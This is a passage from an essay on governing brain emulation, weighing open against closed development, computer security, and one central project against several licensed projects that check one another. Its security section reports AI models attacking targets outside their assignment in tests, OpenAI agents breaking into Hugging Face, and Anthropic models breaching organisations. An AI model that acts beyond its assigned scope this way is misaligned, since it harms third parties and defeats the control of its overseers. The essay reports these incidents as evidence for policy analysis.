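Openness also poses a risk long before the first emulation, because a good partial model of how the brain learns might help AI companies build more capable systems. A project worried about this could publish its imaging methods and wiring maps but withhold the learning rules. It would then have to keep those rules secret for years despite staff turnover, and it would become the single licensor that openness was supposed to remove.

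Another option is to spread the files across a network that nobody owns. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues considered this in *Decentralising the Self* (2024) for networks that link several people's brains through computers. They concluded that decentralised web technology could reduce some risks but would leave open who is responsible for what happens. If someone misused a template stored this way, the victim might have nobody to sue.

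### Whether computers can be secured

A year after the paper appeared, Eckersley sided with researchers who thought secure systems would need new hardware designed from the ground up (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*, 2015). Ordinary chips reveal information through their timing, power use and radio emissions. They also contain smaller processors with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody had by then rigorously re-engineered to resist modern attacks. The TEE.fail attack on server processors in 2025 suggests the problem was still unsolved ten years later.

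Attackers have since gained help from AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them, with the AI doing most of the work. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has measured rapid progress on hacking tasks that AI systems carry out alone, and its May 2026 results exceeded the earlier trend. In September it reported that a new OpenAI model, tested without its usual safeguards against hacking, attacked targets outside its assignment in nearly three in ten simulated runs.

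Some of the breaches in 2026 were real. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April.

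Defenders can use the same tools. In August 2025 the finalists in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran automated systems on open-source programs containing planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. AI could therefore make carefully maintained software much safer over time, and publishing code lets more defenders run such checks.

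That may be enough for computing power, because a host can take back hijacked machines and repair the flaw. But nobody can recall a stolen template, so template owners must keep every intruder out for as long as the files exist. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition may therefore come to hold for computing power while still failing for templates.

Closed development has security problems too, which weakens the argument against openness. If a determined state can break into a secret laboratory, secrecy may keep the software from universities and small countries but not from the most capable hackers. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports keeping templates closed, but gives much weaker support for closing the software.

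### The case for a single project

The usual argument for a single project is that rivals cut corners. Two companies racing to produce the first human emulation would be tempted to skip the rehearsal on a mouse, accept the first willing donor and test the result too briefly. A mistake would harm the person who woke up with a badly fitted brain model. A single project would have less reason to hurry. Even the forum post *AI centralization and the one ring*, which makes the case against centralising AI, accepts that several developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

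Competition could also erode values once emulation works. Eckersley feared that selection for efficiency would lead to a world of "all work and no play". He also suggested that emulations that copied themselves as much as possible might come to own everything without violence. Suppose one group puts all its earnings into new copies and grows by 20 per cent a year, while everyone else keeps some time for leisure and grows by 10 per cent. If the first group starts as 1 per cent of the population, it will make up half after about 53 years and 99 per cent after another 53, even if nobody in the larger group chooses this outcome. A single authority could prevent this by limiting copies, whereas separate states would each be tempted to let their own copies multiply.

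Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention in general to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, Bostrom imagines a world where anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current. Few people would want to do this, but those few would be enough to destroy civilisation. Bostrom argues that surviving such an invention would take very effective policing and global governance. He thinks nobody should be confident that the urn has no black ball, though he does not claim that it has one.

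Emulation is closer to the case in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" where powerful groups gain by striking first than to its case of an easily made bomb. A full copy costs too much for a lone attacker, and a criminal with a compressed one could imprison and torment somebody but not threaten civilisation. A powerful group could gain by striking first because it could run more copies of itself on stolen computers. That risk depends on computer security, so if hosts could protect their machines, much of the vulnerable-world argument for central control would no longer apply.

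Once emulations are compressed enough to run on a few servers, stopping every secret one could require surveillance of almost every building with that many servers. Anyone who captured the project would then control that surveillance too. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could make lasting totalitarian rule more likely.

### The case against it

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most detailed comparison of one project with several, though it is a rough research note about general AI rather than brain emulation. It tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of concentrated power. A single project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial need to share its best systems. It would also work more closely with the government, so the two would be less able to restrain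 each other.

Forethought accepts that a single project could include market rules and formal checks in its design. But a project with no competitors can drop a policy, while a company with competitors has to keep its customers satisfied to survive. For example, a single authority hosting emulations might promise its copies independent advocates, then withdraw the advocates once the copies had no other host to move to.

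Holding the technology centrally may not make it safer from theft. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get a government's best protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but a more attractive target, and can't say which effect is stronger.

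Forethought expects that China would respond to a merged Western project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the project's models, and thinks China might centralise too. An emulation project run by one bloc could provoke the same reaction, and the race would then continue between governments. Within the bloc, regulation could reduce racing without a merger, and competition sometimes improves standards because firms look for faults in each other's work. Outside researchers quickly disputed Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly. If they had all worked for a single emulation authority, they might have hesitated to challenge it.

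Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a point at which the first project to build general AI is far enough ahead to decide what happens to everyone else. The project might publish its models or hand them to elected leaders, but only if it chose to. Emulations that think at human speed and cost $40,000 an hour would not give anyone that kind of lead, so this part of the analogy between general AI and emulation is weak while copies are expensive. It becomes stronger if one project also controls the only compressed templates.

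Centralisation could also happen without any decision on emulation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers whether a US president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing to a government AI project that no private developer could train a leading model. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and such an order would be especially open to challenge without approval from Congress or the courts. If it happened, whoever ran the AI project would also decide whether anyone had the chips to run an emulation.

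### A few projects that check one another

As a middle course, governments could license perhaps five projects in different countries. All would use published software, but each would keep its own scans, templates and computers. How well this protects people depends on what a thief could take. Suppose there are 500 people's templates, each project holds 100 of them, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing everything it holds.

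| Projects | Templates at each | Chance of at least one theft | Average number of templates stolen | Chance that all 500 are stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 10% |
| 5 | 100 | 41% | 50 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 50 | 65% | 50 | one in ten billion |

Dividing the templates doesn't change the average loss, but it makes a total loss very unlikely. The third column applies to a secret that every project shares, such as closed modelling software, because one theft is enough to release it. Software held by five projects is therefore much harder to keep secret than software held by one, which is another reason to publish it and concentrate security effort on the templates.

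A single project might protect its files better. If centralising cut the chance of theft to 5 per cent, the average loss would fall to 25 templates, but the chance of losing all 500 would still be far higher than with five projects. That advantage also depends on the five projects being independent. Eckersley noted that diverse systems are widely claimed to be more secure, because one break-in to a uniform system compromises everything, but he considered the question open. Five projects running identical software on identical chips could all be breached through the same flaw. They could reduce that risk by using chips from different makers and at least two separately written versions of the program.

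The licences would have to require the projects to monitor each other. Each could repeat some of another's tests on new emulations, send inspectors to its sites and hold some of the key shares needed to start a new copy there, so that no project could start one alone. Five directors who know each other well might still agree to ignore one another's breaches. Regulators would need to block mergers, and outsiders would need to be able to check the projects' claims using the published software. A single licensing body could undo the arrangement by revoking four of the five licences, so each project's home country should issue its own under common rules.

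The right number of projects depends on facts that may change. As long as running a copy takes thousands of chips, several projects are tolerable because inspectors can find them and thieves can't easily run what they steal. If a copy can run on a few servers, there is a stronger case for fewer template holders, although having only one is still dangerous if nobody trusts the government that hosts it. The choice also depends on evidence about whether a rival bloc will join a shared project, which would favour centralising, or build its own, which would favour several projects.

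The security question is easier to test in advance. A licensing body could put a dummy file, as large as a template but containing no person, behind the protections it proposes for real ones. It could offer a large reward to anyone who copied the file, including teams using the best AI systems. If someone stole it within months, no project should hold readable templates yet. If it survived for several years, the body would have better grounds for licensing more projects, provided it repeated the test whenever attackers' tools improved.
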